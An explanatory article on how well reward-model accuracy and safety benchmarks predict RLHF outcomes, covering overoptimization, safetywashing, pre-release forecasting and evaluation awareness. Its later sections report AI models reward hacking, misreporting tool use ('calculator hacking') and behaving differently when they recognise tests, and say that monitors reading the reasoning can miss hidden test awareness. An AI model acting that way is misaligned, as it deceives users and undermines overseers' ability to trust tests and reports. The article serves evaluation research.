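In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to agree with their choices. They then train a language model to write answers that score higher. The reward model usually learns to fit

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are its scores for the two answers. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%.

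The standard proxy for a reward model's quality is its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Developers want a better language model, but finding out whether they have one requires a full training run.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 comparisons. In each, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy achieved. If optimising for the standard raises a model's score from 1 to 3, and optimising for the proxy raises it only to 2, the proxy achieves half.

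They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, repeatedly changes the language model's weights to raise the reward. Kendall's tau between accuracy and improvement was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO, which means that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result in about 83% of pairs for best-of-n and 73% for PPO. These reward models differed only in how noisy their labels were, and accuracy could be a worse guide for real ones, which differ in many other ways.

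Wen and colleagues also tried nDCG, the search metric, on sets of five answers per prompt, and it predicted the results about as well as accuracy did. The choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of metric. For mathematics, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on the same kind of prompt, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge language models trained with nine different reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the team used its scores to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original model, though the differences were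 within the margin of error.

Accuracy on an earlier set of Chatbot Arena votes best predicted the later votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, then the most popular reward-model benchmark, correlated negatively with the later votes. But Frick and colleagues had selected reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a metric often fails to rank the best systems correctly even when it separates good systems from bad ones. With nine reward models, the true correlation for the best predictor could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 estimate may also be too high because they compared many metrics and reported the best.

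Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the benchmark's successor, *RewardBench 2*, on a much larger scale. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests, and benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. They then trained language models with PPO using 17 of the reward models. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different starting model than the language model being trained. They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

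### Why equally accurate reward models give different results

Studies from 2026 found weaker correlations. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B as its reward model kept improving. With RRM-32B, the reward also kept rising, but performance on other tests collapsed.

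Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but cites the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A language model trained on such judgements might learn to write lists rather than sympathetic replies. On one benchmark, RRM-32B's reasons did not match a reference explanation in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

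One proposed score counts a choice as correct only if the reason is also right. This stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained models' performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. But the comparison covers only about seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, has a large influence on the result. Without RRM-32B, the published scores give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still looks better, but accuracy looks useful too.

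Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the ground truth. The reward models' accuracy had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the language models' improvement, and in some settings the correlation was negative. They argue that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, while the harm from a mistake depends on which answers the language model tends to write.

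In their simplified model of training, the push towards an answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the model's average reward. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average is −0.62, so the push is 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The model learns the mediocre answer first and can remain stuck on it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the push towards it becomes slightly negative, and the model moves towards the best answer. An error that lowers accuracy has made training faster.

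Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving the model half the reward for each instruction it followed sometimes taught it to follow only the easier one. Rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it to follow both.

One improved accuracy score does not count a mistake if the reward model scores the wrongly preferred answer below the language model's average reward. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with improvement also stayed below 0.4.

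Accuracy also doesn't reflect how far apart the scores are. One reward model might score three answers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, while another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. They have the same accuracy, but the second gives a much weaker training signal. According to Shang and colleagues' account of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), such small differences slow training. That paper also warns that accuracy can be misleading when the benchmark's answers are unlike those the language model writes during training.

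| Study | Reward models | Method | Judge of the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human voters | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Standard tests | 0.87 |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Standard tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
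| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | Below 0.4 |

Best-of-n probably gives higher correlations because the reward model only chooses among answers that the language model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning changes what the language model writes, so it can produce answers that nobody has tested the reward model on.

### What happens when a metric becomes the target

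Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a proxy fails as optimisation continues. They trained proxy reward models to imitate a "gold" standard reward model, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the typical result, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score levels off and then falls.

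For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on factors such as the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.7$, falls to 0.98 at $d = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 7.4$. A developer who tracked only the proxy score would see it rise throughout.

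Random errors alone would not produce this fall. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The reward model would order 75% of pairs correctly. Answers that score 4 points above average would be 2 points better on average, because the other 2 points are error. Optimisation would give half the apparent gain, but true quality would keep rising with further optimisation.

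Quality falls only if a reward model's errors favour answers that optimisation can find. For example, the reward model may overrate long, confident answers, and a language model trained on it can learn to write more of them. Wen and colleagues found that quality hardly fell as optimisation continued with one choice of gold standard, but fell for nearly all the proxies with another, even though the proxies had similar accuracy in both cases.

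As a precaution, developers often penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. The distance is also a poor way to compare methods because, according to a summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning moves a model much further than best-of-n does for the same amount of optimisation.

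Later researchers found the same pattern in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the standard and found that the 2022 formula fitted well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) introduced a formula that includes the amount of preference data. It explained 97 to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies.

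The general shape is therefore well established, but all these experiments used another model as the gold standard. A language model may exploit faults that the proxy and the gold standard share, and this would appear in the results as a real improvement.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A safety benchmark can predict good behaviour without measuring anything specific to safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score based on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with the score. The paper warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

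Capability may therefore be the third factor behind a correlation between such a benchmark and good behaviour, just as the size of the language model can be when researchers compare tools. The benchmark can still be valid, because if more capable models make fewer false statements, a good test of truthfulness should give them higher scores. But then the score adds little to what developers already know from capability tests. Researchers need to compare models of similar capability to show that it adds something.

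Lai and colleagues' stricter score is open to the same doubt, because more capable models generally gave better reasons. Their experiment partly addresses this, since they trained reward models of the same size with and without rewarding correct reasons. At both sizes, rewarding correct reasons raised the stricter score, and the language models trained with those reward models also did better. Differences in size can't explain these gains, but the reference reasons came from a stronger model, so the reward models rewarded for correct reasons also had more information to learn from.

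### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5 series against what happened after release. Their method uses real conversations with the previous model:

1. They take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details.
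2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. A language model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The rate of each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, the same language model checks real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the rates.

They compared these forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. These prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content, so there are 27 changes to predict over three releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall.

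| Actual change in the rate | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The simulation was much better at predicting large changes, which matter most. But nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so a developer can't tell which predictions to trust.

Across three releases, forecast and observed rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that each rate will stay the same.

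Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat that assumption for GPT-5.4. It did not (p = 0.66), though it was more accurate than the assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that changed at least 1.5-fold. It did beat estimates based on Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected errors after seeing the results.

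The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The team repeated the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations to find the cause. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one rather than changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

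Even so, Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They know of no other new kind of misbehaviour in this period, so this result is little evidence of how often the search would miss one.

The method's main weakness is that it tests the new model on conversations from users of the old one. If a new ability leads people to ask for different things, the sample won't include those requests. Pooling in search has a similar weakness. Very rare failures are also hard to find. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

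The observed rates are proxies too, since the same language model that labelled the simulated replies also labelled the real ones. If that model consistently misses a subtle kind of deception, the forecast and the observed rate can agree even though both are too low.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The WildChat test still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, so outsiders can make rough checks.

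### When a model recognises a test

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a search engine ranks documents the same way whether a query comes from TREC or from a member of the public. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises every test and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.1% of tests but in about 0.96% of conversations after release. Adding more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias.

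Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations and test sessions as real use or tests. They also searched the reasoning it had written during those sessions for thoughts about how others would check or score its work:

| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning about being checked or scored |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
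| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 29% |

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, or act on it. GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-Bench session as a test, often because of obvious clues in the format, but its reasoning during those sessions never mentioned a test of its alignment. Its reasoning did mention one in 27% of scheming tests and 0.018% of real conversations. A monitor also judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

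The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more direct evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, because misaligned behaviour became more common when researchers weakened the model's ability to recognise tests. Neither experiment shows how much this recognition distorts the rates of misaligned behaviour measured in ordinary safety tests.

Simulated conversations avoid most of the clues, but they are harder to produce for agents that edit files or use other software. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the software's responses to coding agents. A third model, shown pairs of real and simulated sessions, mistook the simulated one for the real one in only 12% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model could consult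 the original session, a copy of the code, past responses from the same tools and read-only versions of online services.

These checks depend partly on models writing out their reasoning. If a future model recognises a test but doesn't mention this in its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning will miss it, and the model's safety scores may look more trustworthy than they are.
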